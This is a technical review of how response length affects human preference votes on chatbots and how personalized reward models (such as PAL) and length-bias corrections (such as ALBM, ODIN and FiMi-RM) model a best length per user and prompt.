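*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzes 137,293 votes, excluding ties, on French-language responses in Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. The median response had 691 tokens, and half had between 380 and 1,138.

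When Zilinskas and colleagues include all their measures of formatting and language in the model, each standard deviation of extra length raises the odds of winning by 8.3%, which turns an even chance into a 52% chance. This figure isn't comparable with the much larger Arena result, because they measure length in tokens rather than log tokens. They also hold constant the share of distinct words in a response, which falls automatically as a text gets longer and so accounts for part of the association with length.

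Their more useful result comes from splitting the votes at the median length. An extra standard deviation of length raises the odds of winning by 44.6% among shorter answers, but by only 6.3% among longer ones. These increases turn an even contest into a 59% and a 52% chance of winning, respectively.

A model that is linear in log length also predicts that an extra token matters less in a long answer. Under that model, a token would matter about three times as much at 380 tokens as at 1,138, which are typical lengths for the two halves. The two reported effects differ by a factor of six in log-odds, so the preference seems to flatten faster than the logarithm. The comparison is rough because each half covers a wide range of lengths, and length may overlap with the other language measures to a different degree in each.

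Voters may have this preference because they glance at the two responses and choose the one that looks more thorough. If so, the association should weaken in longer conversations. For bold text, it falls from 15.8% higher odds per standard deviation in single-turn conversations to 3.1% in longer ones. For length, the drop from 10.9% to 7.7% is not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that the preference for length persists under closer reading, because people choose whether to continue a conversation.

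### Ratings of very short responses

In PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, participants rated up to four responses to the same prompt on a scale from 1 to 100. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 29,347 of these responses, rated by 1,396 people. The median response had only 57 words.

Responses one standard deviation longer in log word count scored 5.56 points higher. This was the strongest association among the 12 features measured, but small compared with the median gap of 52 points between the best- and worst-rated responses in a conversation. When participants later compared two responses from the same model, the association was still positive but fell to 1.84 points. As on Arena, the slope depended on the request. It was steeper for longer prompts and for conversations about controversial topics.

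Chen and colleagues also used a set of rules to identify participants' comments that asked for a different length. By this count, 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed responses, and 7% asked for shorter ones. The true shares are probably higher, because the rules identified only about a fifth of the requests that a human coder would have found. Since the responses were this short, it is unsurprising that more participants asked for longer ones than for shorter ones. Someone whose ideal is 150 words would ask for more in PRISM but might ask for less on Arena, where a typical response has about 370 tokens, or roughly 280 words.

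Participants' requests were consistent with their ratings. Those who asked for shorter responses in other conversations gave length less weight, and by this estimate someone who did so every time would give it almost none. How important participants considered seven abstract qualities, such as helpfulness and creativity, mostly did not predict the weight they gave length. Asking people directly about length therefore seems a more promising way to learn what length they want than asking them about a list of general values.

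PRISM links each person's ratings across conversations, which makes it possible to separate differences between people from differences between conversations. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person's ratings vary, the average weight on length is 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people consistently favor shorter responses, the same share as on Arena. The weight varies just as much between one person's conversations. Counting both sources of variation, about 17% of conversations would have a negative weight on length. The median of six conversations per person was too few to identify the 9%, since estimates from two halves of a person's conversations correlated at only 0.02.

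### Does the preference level off or reverse?

Fradkin et al. and Chen et al. both fit a straight line in log length, with no squared term, so they could not have detected a peak even if the data contained one. Very different curves can have the same average slope.

If log lengths follow a normal distribution, a straight line fitted to the votes approximately recovers the average slope of the true curve, whatever its shape. Curves with different shapes can therefore fit the same Arena figures. The three curves in the table all have an average slope of 0.39. The plateau curve rises until about 1,200 tokens and then stays flat. The peaked curve reaches its maximum at about 1,700 tokens and falls with the squared distance from that point in log length.

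| Curve | 400 tokens over 200 | 2,000 over 1,000 | 8,000 over 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| Plateau | 57% | 52% | 50% |
| Peak | 57% | 51% | 46% |

The result from Compar:IA counts against a straight line, but it fits a plateau and a peak about equally well. Those two curves differ by about one percentage point up to 2,000 tokens, and by more only at lengths that few of the responses reach.

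A peak could also be mistaken for differences in taste between users. With the peaked curve, the slope between two responses depends on how long both are, and its standard deviation across pairs would be at least 0.21. A model with no squared term could attribute much of this variation to users. Some of the 9% who seem to prefer shorter responses may have been comparing two very long ones.

The missing term also affects predictions. Fradkin and colleagues simulate giving a language model instructions based on a user's tastes, such as keeping answers short, and predict that users would choose the tailored response 68% of the time. They collected no new votes to test this. For a user with a positive slope, their model predicts the same benefit from every doubling of length, including the step from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens.

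The Arena data could probably reveal a turning point. Distinguishing the 46% in the table from 50% takes about 1,000 comparisons. If the lengths of the two responses were unrelated, about 1,300 votes, or 1% of the total, would compare two responses of more than 1,700 tokens. The real number is probably higher, because a prompt that gets a long answer from one model tends to get one from another. Fradkin and colleagues tried a squared term for the models' benchmark scores, and its coefficient was 0 with a standard error of 0.01. The votes are public, so anyone can add a squared term for length and then check the result with separate slopes for short and long responses.

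Zilinskas and colleagues came closest to such a check. Their split at the median resembles a two-lines test with its breakpoint at 691 tokens. The upper slope is still positive, so there is no sign of a peak there. But the upper half runs from 691 tokens to several thousand, so utility could rise until 1,500 tokens and then fall, and the average slope might still be slightly positive. Splitting the long answers into several groups would show whether the slope turns negative among the longest.

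PRISM is the least suitable of the three datasets for this question. A length cap cut off 12.9% of its responses mid-sentence, so it lacks the responses most likely to seem too long.

### Lawyers who preferred the longer document

*JudgmentBench* describes a follow-up experiment that varied length on purpose, which none of these three studies did. Lawyers had compared pairs of documents written by a language model, where one was meant to be excellent and the other good or intermediate. The excellent one was nearly always longer. For the follow-up, the researchers kept the excellent document and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than the excellent one by as many words as it had been shorter. For example, if the excellent document had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the rewritten version had about 3,000.

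Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of these new pairs. They had chosen the excellent document 70.3% of the time when it was longer, but chose it only 43.7% of the time when it was shorter.

This design compares a middle length with both a shorter and a longer one, so it says something about a peak. Let $Q$ be the advantage that the excellent document gets from its content. Let $L_1$ be what the first step up in length adds to the longer document's chance of winning, and $L_2$ what the second step adds. Then

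$$0.5 + Q + L_1 = 0.703 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.5 + Q - L_2 = 0.437$$

The second equation gives $L_2 = Q + 0.063$. If these lawyers liked the middle length best, $L_2$ would be negative, and the excellent documents would need to have worse content than their rivals. If both steps matter equally, as the researchers assume, each step adds 13.3 percentage points and content adds 7.0, so length accounts for about two thirds of the excellent documents' original advantage.

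The evidence against a peak at the middle length is fairly weak. A dozen people made all 300 judgements, and even if the judgements were independent, 43.7% would be only about two standard errors below 50%. Besides being longer, the rewritten documents may have contained more useful analysis.

The size of the difference in length seemed to matter less than its direction. The researchers divided the original comparisons into four groups by the difference in word count. Lawyers chose the better document 64%, 67%, 71% and 66% of the time, going from the group with the smallest differences to the group with the largest. A peak might produce the drop in the last group, where the documents differed by 962 to 3,171 words, but the drop is also within the range of chance.

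Even if the lawyers' preference is real, other readers may not share it. A lawyer checking an analysis of a merger agreement has reasons to want every exception covered, but someone asking why bread dough needs to rest does not.

### Emoji, tables and accuracy

The Arena votes also suggest that users disagree about emoji, tables and links. Emoji raise utility by 0.10 on average, but the standard deviation across users is 0.99, so 46% of users dislike them. A response with a table beats an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time, yet 42% of users prefer no table. Users disagree most about links, which have an average effect of −0.06 and a standard deviation of 1.5.

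On Compar:IA, one standard deviation more emoji raises a response's odds of winning by 3.3%. This average may also be small because some users like emoji and others dislike them, but this is hard to tell because the data do not identify users.

Hedging probably has a best level, but the Arena study can't show one because it records only whether a response hedges. On average, users slightly dislike both assertive and tentative wording. The dislike of tentative wording could mean that less hedging is always better, or that responses that hedge tend to hedge too much.

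Fradkin and colleagues used a more flexible curve for accuracy than for length. A language model scored each response's accuracy from 0 to 10, and each step down the scale could reduce the response's value to users by a different amount, as long as a lower score was never better. Most of the loss in value was at the bottom of the scale. A typical user picks a response scored 7 over one scored 3 in 73% of cases, but picks one scored 10 over one scored 7 in only 57%.

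The model also implies that 16% of users give accuracy no weight. A version that allows negative weights fits the data equally well and implies that 10% of users mildly prefer less accurate answers. Few people can really want that. The result more likely comes from errors by the language model that scored the responses, or from mistakes that voters didn't notice. The data don't settle whether the curve for accuracy should be monotone, but the implausibility of preferring less accurate answers is a good reason to require it. There is no similar reason to require a straight line for length.

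### The length people like and the length that helps them

Votes measure which response people prefer, which may not be the one that serves them best. Fradkin and colleagues found that accuracy affects votes less on prompts where the winning answers are long and heavily formatted. When this tendency is one standard deviation stronger for a prompt, a perfect response's chance of beating one scored 7 falls from 57% to 54%. If mistakes are harder to spot in long answers, people may choose longer answers that leave them worse informed.

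The experiment by Friedman and colleagues addresses this more directly. People noticed the most errors in medium-length answers, but the 95% intervals are wide and overlap. The interval for the chance of noticing an error was 36% to 71% for medium answers, 13% to 42% for short ones, and 17% to 49% for long ones. Length made little difference when the answer was correct, and people accepted it between 71% and 81% of the time.

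The lengths in this experiment also differed greatly from those on Arena. The answers had 42 to 150 words, with a median of 70, so even the "long" ones would be fairly short for a chatbot. The planted errors were also all of one kind, a final yes or no that contradicted the sound reasoning before it. A reader can catch such an error by comparing the conclusion with the steps before it, which may be easiest when there are enough steps to follow but not too many to remember. Catching an invented fact in the middle of a long report is a different problem, and the best length for that could be different too.

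The researchers did not ask participants which length they preferred, so the experiment cannot show whether preference and benefit diverge. Friedman and colleagues cite a note-taking study in which preference and benefit did diverge. People preferred more help from an AI system because it took less effort, but they scored better on tests with an intermediate amount. A similar experiment on length would have people choose between versions of an answer and also test their understanding.

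Longer answers also have drawbacks that don't affect voters. Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025), in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, tested 12 language models, now old, on factual questions and labeled the purpose of each part of 500 responses. About 42% of the text directly answered the question. The rest included explanations, extra facts, repetition and irrelevant material. Asking for the minimal answer cut length by up to 88% and energy use by up to 58%.

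Poddar and colleagues report that quality didn't fall, but they measured it by overlap with short reference answers, which favors brevity. Some users would miss the explanations. The votes don't record energy use or how often readers catch mistakes, so a developer who wants to take these into account has to measure them separately and decide how much preference to trade for them.

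## Fitting best levels that differ by person and by prompt

Suppose three people ask a chatbot the same question, and their ideal answers are 100, 300 and 800 words long. A reward model that treats all users alike can favor only one length. The table shows each user's utility for three candidates, computed from squared distance with $w=0.25$ and length in hundreds of words, as in earlier examples.

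| Length of answer | User who wants 100 | User who wants 300 | User who wants 800 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 words | −1.00 | 0 | −6.25 | −2.42 |
| 400 words | −2.25 | −0.25 | −4.00 | −2.17 |
| 450 words | −3.06 | −0.56 | −3.06 | −2.23 |

Average utility peaks at 400 words, the mean of the three ideals. A majority vote picks 300 words, the median, because two of the three users prefer it to any longer answer and two prefer it to any shorter one. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that the median ideal always wins when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences on one scale. A 450-word answer maximizes the utility of the worst-off user. None of these lengths suits the third user, who would choose an 800-word answer over the 400-word one 98% of the time.

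If a developer pools the users' comparisons, the winning answer depends on how consistently the users choose. With these utilities, the 300-word answer beats the 400-word one in 48% of the pooled choices, but with $w=1$ it would win 57%. When choices are noisy, a strong preference counts for more than a weak one, as in an average. If a user is perfectly consistent, even a mild preference counts as a full vote.

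Measuring length on a logarithmic scale lowers the mean of the three ideals from 400 words to 288 but leaves the median at 300.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal response and another who prefers a casual one. A pooled reward model scores the two responses about equally and satisfies neither. This failure is harder to notice with ideal lengths, because the average curve has the same shape as each user's own curve, with a clear peak at 400 words, a length nobody wants.

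### Personal slopes and personal ideal points

In their studies of Arena and PRISM, Fradkin and colleagues and Chen and colleagues give each person a separate slope on log length. This looks like the opposite of an ideal-point model, since it sorts people into those who like length and those who dislike it. But the two are close relatives. If person $i$ has ideal point $t_i$ and everyone shares the same $w$, then

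$$-w(x-t_i)^2 = 2wt_i\,x - wx^2 - wt_i^2$$

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels when the person compares two of them. That leaves a personal slope, $2wt_i$, and a squared term that everyone shares. A random-slope model with one common squared term is therefore an ideal-point model, and a study that fits only the slopes leaves out the squared term. With that term included, a person with slope $s_i$ has an ideal point of $s_i/(2w)$.

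In the Arena estimates, 9% of users have a negative slope. Because the model has no squared term, this implies that they prefer the shorter of any two answers, even if it has only five words. If the model had a squared term and measured log length from its average, a negative slope would mean only that a user's ideal is below the typical length, about 370 tokens, and a positive slope would mean that it is above. The share of users with negative slopes might also change, because adding the term would change the estimated slopes.

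The PRISM model needs no other change. It gives each conversation its own constant, which absorbs $-wt_i^2$. Its slopes already vary between people and between one person's conversations, so the ideal point would have one adjustment for the person and one for the conversation.

Voters in the Arena model could also reject both responses. The constant doesn't cancel when a voter weighs a response against rejecting both, so an analyst would have to add the constant or leave the rejections out.

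Sharing one $w$ across people assumes that missing the ideal by a given amount bothers everyone equally. Letting the curvature vary by person too would be more realistic, but each ideal point would then be a ratio of two uncertain personal estimates. If the curvatures followed a normal distribution, some people would also get a curve with no peak.

A neural reward model with personal slopes on length may already contain the squared term, because the part of the score that all users share can learn $-wx^2$. To find anyone's ideal length, an analyst would still have to work out how much of that shared score is due to length.

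### How PAL works

PAL puts personal ideal points into the reward model itself. Its developers, Chen and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied PRISM), use a neural network $f$ to turn each prompt and response into a point in a learned space. They describe each user as a mixture of a few prototypes. In the first version, PAL-A, user $i$'s score for response $y$ to prompt $c$ is

$$\lVert f(y,c)-f(a_i)\rVert^2, \qquad a_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_{ik}\,p_k$$

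All users have the same $K$ prototypes $p_k$, but each user has their own shares $\pi_{ik}$, which are nonnegative and add up to 1. A user might be 70% one prototype and 30% another. The score is a squared distance, so lower is better, and a developer has to reverse its sign before using it as a reward.

PAL-A gives a user the same ideal point for every prompt. PAL-B lets it depend on the prompt by replacing each prototype with a function $g_k$ that turns the prompt into a vector. It scores a response by a dot product:

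$$\langle f(y),\,z_i(c)\rangle, \qquad z_i(c)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_{ik}\,g_k(c)$$

Both versions learn in the same way.

1. Start with random values for the network, the prototypes and every user's shares.
2. Draw a batch of comparisons, each labeled with the user who made it.
3. Mix the prototypes according to that user's shares to get the ideal point.
4. Compute the distance or dot product for both responses.
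5. Measure how badly the difference predicts the user's choice, adjust all the values to reduce the error, and repeat with a new batch.

For a new user, the developer freezes the network and prototypes and fits only the $K$ shares. Before the user has made any choices, these shares can start at the average of existing users' shares.

If $f$ is linear, PAL-A's formula expands into a squared term that all users share and a linear term that differs between them, as in the random-slope model. Chen and colleagues use this to prove that when the number of users is at least roughly the square of the dimension of the space, the number of comparisons each must provide depends on the number of prototypes and not on the dimension.

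### What PAL's tests show

The experiment in the main text uses summaries of Reddit posts. In the table, "ordinary training" means direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. P-DPO is an earlier personalized version of this method. PAL has two prototypes and uses ten comparisons from each new user.

| Method | Accuracy, users in training data | Accuracy, new users |
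|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| P-DPO, five groups | 91.1% | 54.6% |
| PAL-A | 90.0% | 73.4% |
| PAL-B | 92.8% | 91.6% |

P-DPO does poorly on new users because it treats them all alike. PAL-B adapts almost completely after ten comparisons, while PAL-A reaches only 74.4% after 100.

However, the labels in this experiment follow a rule about length. Each of the ten training workers and 31 new workers either always prefers the longer summary or always prefers the shorter one. Counting words and learning one sign per worker would predict nearly every label. The experiment shows that PAL can separate opposite tastes, but none of its workers has a best length.

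An earlier version of the paper by Chen and colleagues used the workers' own choices. Accuracy was 59.3% with one prototype and 59.7% with five, so personal ideal points hardly helped.

The image experiments have similar limits. On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices between generated images, PAL-B reached 70.5% accuracy, against 68.0% for a much larger model. But Chen and colleagues report that PAL beats earlier models on this dataset even with a single prototype, and people who labeled the same training pair agreed 94% of the time. In another experiment, they tinted the images and simulated two groups of users, again with opposite tastes, one preferring red and the other blue. PAL's accuracy was 95.2%, against 75.4% for a model that treated everyone alike.

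Only the simulations contain true ideal points. In one, each of 100 simulated users had one of three ideal points in a two-dimensional space and always chose the item nearer to it. PAL-A predicted 72% of new choices with one prototype, 84% with two and 91% with three. So the method can recover ideal points when they exist and the model has the right form.

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that PAL did worse on real users' choices between texts than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on everyone's choices. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, PAL scored 57.3% on Arena users and 56.7% on PRISM users, while the Bradley-Terry model scored 67.2% and 63.3%. This isn't a clean test of ideal points, because the Bradley-Terry model learned from a broader, unfiltered set of comparisons and PAL may not have used distances. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized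 Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, implemented PAL with a dot product, and *P-GenRM* may have done the same.

### A peak in a learned space

PAL-A's utility peaks at a point in the learned space, but it may not peak at any particular length. For example, if the network places answers along a line by log length and a user's ideal point lies beyond the longest answer, that user's reward increases with length across all the answers. A developer can check for this by making the audit checklist's plot of score against length separately for each user.

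PAL-A mixes prototypes before applying the network, so a user halfway between a 100-word prototype and an 800-word one may not have an ideal length between the two. If the network is linear, no user's ideal can lie outside the range of the prototypes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL won't generalize to users whose ideals fall outside that range.

PAL-B has a peak in its learned space only because it rescales every response's vector to length 1. This puts all responses on a sphere, the special case in which the squared terms cancel and the response with the largest dot product is also the nearest to the user's vector $z_i(c)$.

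Suppose the network places answers of 50, 300 and 3,000 words on a circle at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, and the user's vector points to 45 degrees. The dot products are 0.71, 1 and 0.71, so the 300-word answer scores highest. Without the rescaling, the network could place the same answers along a straight line. The dot product would rise or fall steadily along it, so the 300-word answer could never score highest. Anyone who reimplements PAL with a plain dot product should check that they have kept the rescaling.

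### When positions have to be learned too

When the attribute is measured length, only the ideal points have to be estimated. In a learned space, the positions of the responses have to be estimated too, which makes it impossible to tell an ideal-point model from a monotone one by fit alone. The same problem arises with questionnaire statements when their positions are estimated.

An unfolding model can also fit perfectly without revealing anything about people's preferences. Classical unfolding programs search for positions of people and items whose distances match the people's rankings, after rescaling the rankings to fit as well as possible. If the rescaling can turn different ranks into the same number, the program can place all the people at the center of a circle and all the items on its edge. Every person is then equally far from every item, and the rescaled rankings match these distances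 exactly. Psychologists call this a degenerate solution.

Training on choices with the Bradley-Terry loss discourages this collapse. Equal distances give every pair a predicted probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69 per comparison, and any consistent preference in the data allows a better fit. But an ideal point can also move outward without limit. If a user chose the longer response every time, the choices establish only the direction of the preference, and the loss keeps falling as that user's ideal point moves further out.

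Giving every response its own free position would be even worse. Most responses appear in only one comparison, so the model could fit each choice by moving the chosen response closer to the user. PAL avoids this by computing positions from the text. A developer who cares about length can also give measured length its own term, $-w(x-t_i)^2$, and let the learned space represent everything else.

### How many comparisons locate an ideal point

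When the positions are known, Massimino and Davenport show how the number of comparisons depends on the precision required. Suppose there are $n$ attributes, the ideal point lies within a distance $R$ of a known center, and the user always chooses the nearer item. Apart from a small term for the chance of failure, randomly generated pairs locate every possible ideal point to within $\varepsilon$ after about

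$$C\,\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\,n\log\frac{R\sqrt{n}}{\varepsilon}$$

comparisons, where $C$ is a constant. They also prove that no fixed set of fewer than about $0.74\,nR/\varepsilon$ comparisons can guarantee this precision, so only the logarithm leaves room for improvement. Halving the error takes about twice as many comparisons, and so does doubling the number of attributes.

The spacing of the items also matters. If they are too close together, nearly all the boundaries between pairs pass near the center and give little information about users far from it, while if they are too far apart, many boundaries miss the region.

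Choosing each pair based on the user's earlier answers takes far fewer comparisons, because the number then grows with the logarithm of $R/\varepsilon$. Suppose a user's ideal length is between 50 and 3,200 words and distance is measured in log words. A choice between 200 and 800 words, whose midpoint is 400, halves the range. If the user picks the longer answer, the next pair could be 800 and 1,600. After four answers, the longest length still possible is 1.3 times the shortest. A fixed set would need 15 pairs to guarantee the same precision.

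Real users are less consistent. The user from earlier sections has an ideal of 300 words, and $w$ on the log scale is set so that they choose 200 words over 100 in 68% of choices. If $w$ is known and the content is equal, about 8 choices between a 150-word response and a 600-word one estimate the ideal with a standard error of half a doubling. Reducing the error to a quarter of a doubling takes about 33 choices, and the 95% interval still runs from about 210 to 420 words.

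Few users will make 33 such choices for one type of prompt, so estimating one person's best level also requires other people's data. A random-slope model uses that data to pull each person's estimate towards the population average, most strongly when that person has made few choices. PAL uses it to learn prototypes and restricts each user to a mixture of them, which works well only if the prototypes cover new users' tastes.

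### Letting the prompt set the level

The best length can vary by prompt even for one person, but the prompt may have little influence on an ordinary reward model's choices. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained six reward models and replaced every test prompt with the words "empty prompt". The models picked the human-preferred response 58% to 65% of the time, compared with 56% to 64% with the real prompts, and at least 88% of their choices stayed the same. A model that largely ignores the prompt can't learn that a yes-or-no question calls for a shorter answer than a request for a tutorial.

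Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, make the effect of length depend on the prompt. Their method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), scores response $y$ to prompt $c$ as

$$r(c,y)=q(c,y)+p(c)\,\ell(c,y)$$

Training pushes the quality score $q$ to be uncorrelated with length and the length score $\ell$ to be strongly correlated with length. The weight $p$ depends only on the prompt. It could be high for "Explain to me like I'm five", where Bu and colleagues expect people to want detail, and low for a specific factual question.

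On a question-answering dataset, ALBM agreed with human choices 63.2% of the time, compared with 62.2% for an ordinary reward model. Two methods that reduce the effect of length regardless of the prompt scored 59.1% and 57.9%. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.51 to −0.02.

Bu and colleagues then used the reward models to train language models. Responses averaged 228 tokens with ALBM and 261 with the ordinary reward. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the ALBM-trained model's responses in 37% of comparisons and the other model's in 28%, with the rest tied. A bias toward longer responses doesn't explain this result, because the ALBM-trained model's responses were shorter on average.

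Bu and colleagues open their paper with a saying of Confucius that excess and deficiency are equally at fault. That describes a peak, but ALBM has no term for one. The prompt changes how much a longer response gains, and training pushes the length score towards a straight line in length. The missing piece is the same as in the random-slope studies. If $\ell$ is simply the length $x$, adding a shared squared term gives

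$$p(c)\,x-wx^2$$

which peaks at $p(c)/(2w)$. The prompt would then set the best length instead of only a slope. Letting $p$ depend on the user as well would give each user a best length for each prompt.

Some prompts state a length limit, such as "150 words or less". The reward models that Cai and colleagues trained on ordinary comparisons were no better than chance at telling which of two suitable responses met such a limit. Adding limits to the prompts in ordinary comparisons taught the models to prefer responses that met them, but made the models worse at judging quality.

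Their solution, the response-conditioned Bradley-Terry model, compares one response under two prompts. Suppose a rater chose a 300-word answer about bread dough over a 50-word one. The 300-word answer should score higher with the original prompt than with the same prompt plus "150 words or less", which it violates. The 50-word answer should score higher with the limit, which it meets, than without it. If $c$ is the original prompt, $c^-$ adds a limit that the chosen response $y_w$ violates, and $c^+$ adds one that the rejected response $y_l$ meets, the loss is

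$$-\log\sigma\big(r(c,y_w)-r(c^-,y_w)\big)-\lambda\log\sigma\big(r(c^+,y_l)-r(c,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\lambda$ balances the two parts. The response is the same within each part, so neither its quality nor its length alone can explain the difference in score. The model has to learn how the length relates to the limit.

A limit such as "150 words or less" sets a maximum but no best length, because a 20-word response obeys it as well as a 140-word one does. To teach the model that a length can be best, a developer could pair one response with two requests, "about 300 words" and "about 800 words", and train the model to score it higher under the request whose target is closer to its length. A 500-word response would score higher under the first request, since it is below the midpoint of 550. The labels would come from word counts, so the model would learn to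 follow a stated target. When a prompt doesn't state one, the developer still has to infer it from people's choices.

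## Turning a best level into a training reward

A reward model with the wrong shape can rank typical responses well and still do harm in training, because the language model's responses shift toward higher reward. How far they shift depends on whether the reward has a peak.

### How far a reward moves the length

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the language model that best trades reward against the penalty for drift, whose weight is β. If the starting model gives response $y$ to prompt $c$ with probability $\pi_0(y\mid c)$, the trained model's probability is

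$$\pi^*(y\mid c)\propto \pi_0(y\mid c)\,e^{r(c,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reward depends only on length $x$, and the starting model's lengths follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. With a linear reward $sx$, the new distribution of lengths is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{sx}{\beta}\right)$$

Completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same variance and a mean of $\mu+s\sigma^2/\beta$. If lengths start with a mean of 300 words and a standard deviation of 100, then $\mu=3$ and $\sigma^2=1$ in hundreds of words. With a slope of $s=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the mean moves to $3+0.5/0.1=8$, or 800 words.

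With the quadratic reward $-w(x-t)^2$, the exponent contains two squared terms, and completing the square gives a mean of

$$\frac{\mu/\sigma^2+2wt/\beta}{1/\sigma^2+2w/\beta}$$

This is a weighted average of the starting mean and the ideal point. With $t=4$ and $w=0.25$, it is $(3+20)/(1+5)=3.83$, or 383 words. Reducing β puts more weight on the ideal point, but the mean can never pass it.

The table shows the mean length in words after training. It includes a plateau, which rises with the same slope as the line up to 400 words and then stays flat.

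| Reward | Start at 300 words, β = 0.1 | Start at 300 words, β = 0.01 | Start at 1,000 words, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 800 | 5,300 | 1,500 |
| Plateau from 400 words | 433 | 451 | 1,000 |
| Peak at 400 words | 383 | 398 | 500 |

In the last column, only the peak shortens the responses.

The straight line has the same slope as the peaked curve at 300 words, so the two are hard to tell apart from comparisons between answers of about that length. If the peaked curve is the raters' true utility, average utility is −0.50 before training. Training on the peaked reward raises it to −0.05, but training on the line lowers it to −4.25.

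Real training may stop well short of these lengths. A mean of 800 words is five standard deviations above the starting mean, and the starting model would exceed 800 words only about once in 3.5 million responses. The language model can reach that mean only gradually, as its own responses grow longer.

The size of the reward matters too. Sun and colleagues' argument that only the order of the scores counts applies to picking the best response from a set, but not to this kind of training. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, doubling a reward has the same effect as halving β, so two reward models that rank every pair identically can produce different language models. In the example, doubling the linear reward moves the mean from 800 words to 1,300, while doubling the peaked one moves it only from 383 to 391.

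### Removing the bias without the preference

Most remedies for length bias aim to make rewards independent of length, which is the wrong goal if people prefer a particular length. To compare the remedies, suppose raters' utility peaks at 400 words ($t=4$, in hundreds of words), again with $w=0.25$, and the reward model wrongly adds $b$ for each additional hundred words. Its score then peaks at $t+b/(2w)$, which is 500 words if $b=0.5$.

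The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty of $\alpha$ per hundred words, which moves the peak to $t+(b-\alpha)/(2w)$. A penalty of 0.5 returns the peak to the raters' 400 words, but a penalty of 1 moves it to 300. So a linear penalty can preserve the raters' best length, provided the developer knows the size of the bias.

A single length penalty doesn't suit every reward model, because their scores are on different scales. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) subtracted 0.001 per character from the scores of 33 reward models. The average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.29 to 0.21. The penalty had almost no effect on one strongly biased model and made some others prefer shorter responses.

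*ODIN* (2024) learns the length correction from data. It trains a reward model with two outputs whose sum is trained to predict raters' choices. Training also pushes one output to correlate with length and the other not to, and the developer discards the length output before reinforcement learning. The remaining output's rank correlation with length was 0.01, against 0.42 for an ordinary reward model, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

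A reward can have zero correlation with length and still have a peak, but removing the correlation can move that peak. If the lengths in the training data are normally distributed with mean $\mu$, the straight line that best fits $bx-w(x-t)^2$ has slope $b+2w(t-\mu)$. Subtracting this line leaves

$$-w(x-\mu)^2+\text{constant}$$

The peak is now at the average length of the data, whatever the raters' ideal was. If the data average 300 words, removing the bias also removes the raters' preference for 400. This outcome is the simplest but not certain, because a neural network can also reach zero correlation in other ways.

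*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method that assumes no particular curve. The developer trains a small second model on inputs blurred with random noise, so that it learns simple patterns such as length, and discards it before reinforcement learning. If raters' preference peaks at a certain length, the small model could learn that preference too, and the developer would then discard it along with the model.

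### Fitting the whole curve and subtracting it

Huang and colleagues' method corrects the rewards from a reward model that has already been trained. For each response, it uses local regression to estimate the average reward of responses of about the same length, then subtracts that average. This raised accuracy on a benchmark for reward models by an average of 3.11 points. They also used the corrected rewards to train Llama-3-8B. With one reward model, training on the original rewards lengthened its responses from 1,967 to 2,404 characters, while training on the corrected rewards shortened them to 1,867. The length-controlled win rate was 51.4% with the correction and 41.8% without it.

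The method assumes that responses of any two lengths are equally good on average. If raters prefer a particular length, it subtracts that preference along with the bias. For cases where the assumption fails, Huang and colleagues add a constant that sets how much of the curve to subtract. But subtracting half of the curve leaves half of both the bias and the preference.

FiMi-RM, from Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fits the curve during training.

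1. Train an ordinary reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss.
2. Train a small network to predict that model's rewards from length alone.
3. Keep training the reward model to predict raters' choices, but penalize any correlation between its rewards and the small network's predictions. The two models take turns, eight steps at a time.

The small network learned a curve that rises almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattens and sometimes dips slightly. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. The last two columns describe language models that Zhao and colleagues trained on each reward model's choices.

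| Reward model | Accuracy when the chosen response is longer | Accuracy when the rejected response is longer | Length-controlled win rate | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 58.6% | 254 |
| Linear penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 57.7% | 227 |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 58.9% | 244 |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 62.2% | 174 |

The fall from 80.7% to 73.6% could mean that the reward model lost a shortcut, as Zhao and colleagues interpret it, or that it lost a real preference for longer answers. The length-controlled win rate can't distinguish between these explanations, because it also treats the effect of length as bias. The ordinary win rate is better evidence that responses improved, since it rose from 61.7% to 67.3% even though they became shorter.

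The dip in the fitted curve could likewise mean either that raters dislike very long answers or that the long answers in this dataset are worse in other ways. FiMi-RM removes the dip in either case. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences may depend on length, and the votes on Arena and Compar:IA suggest that they do.

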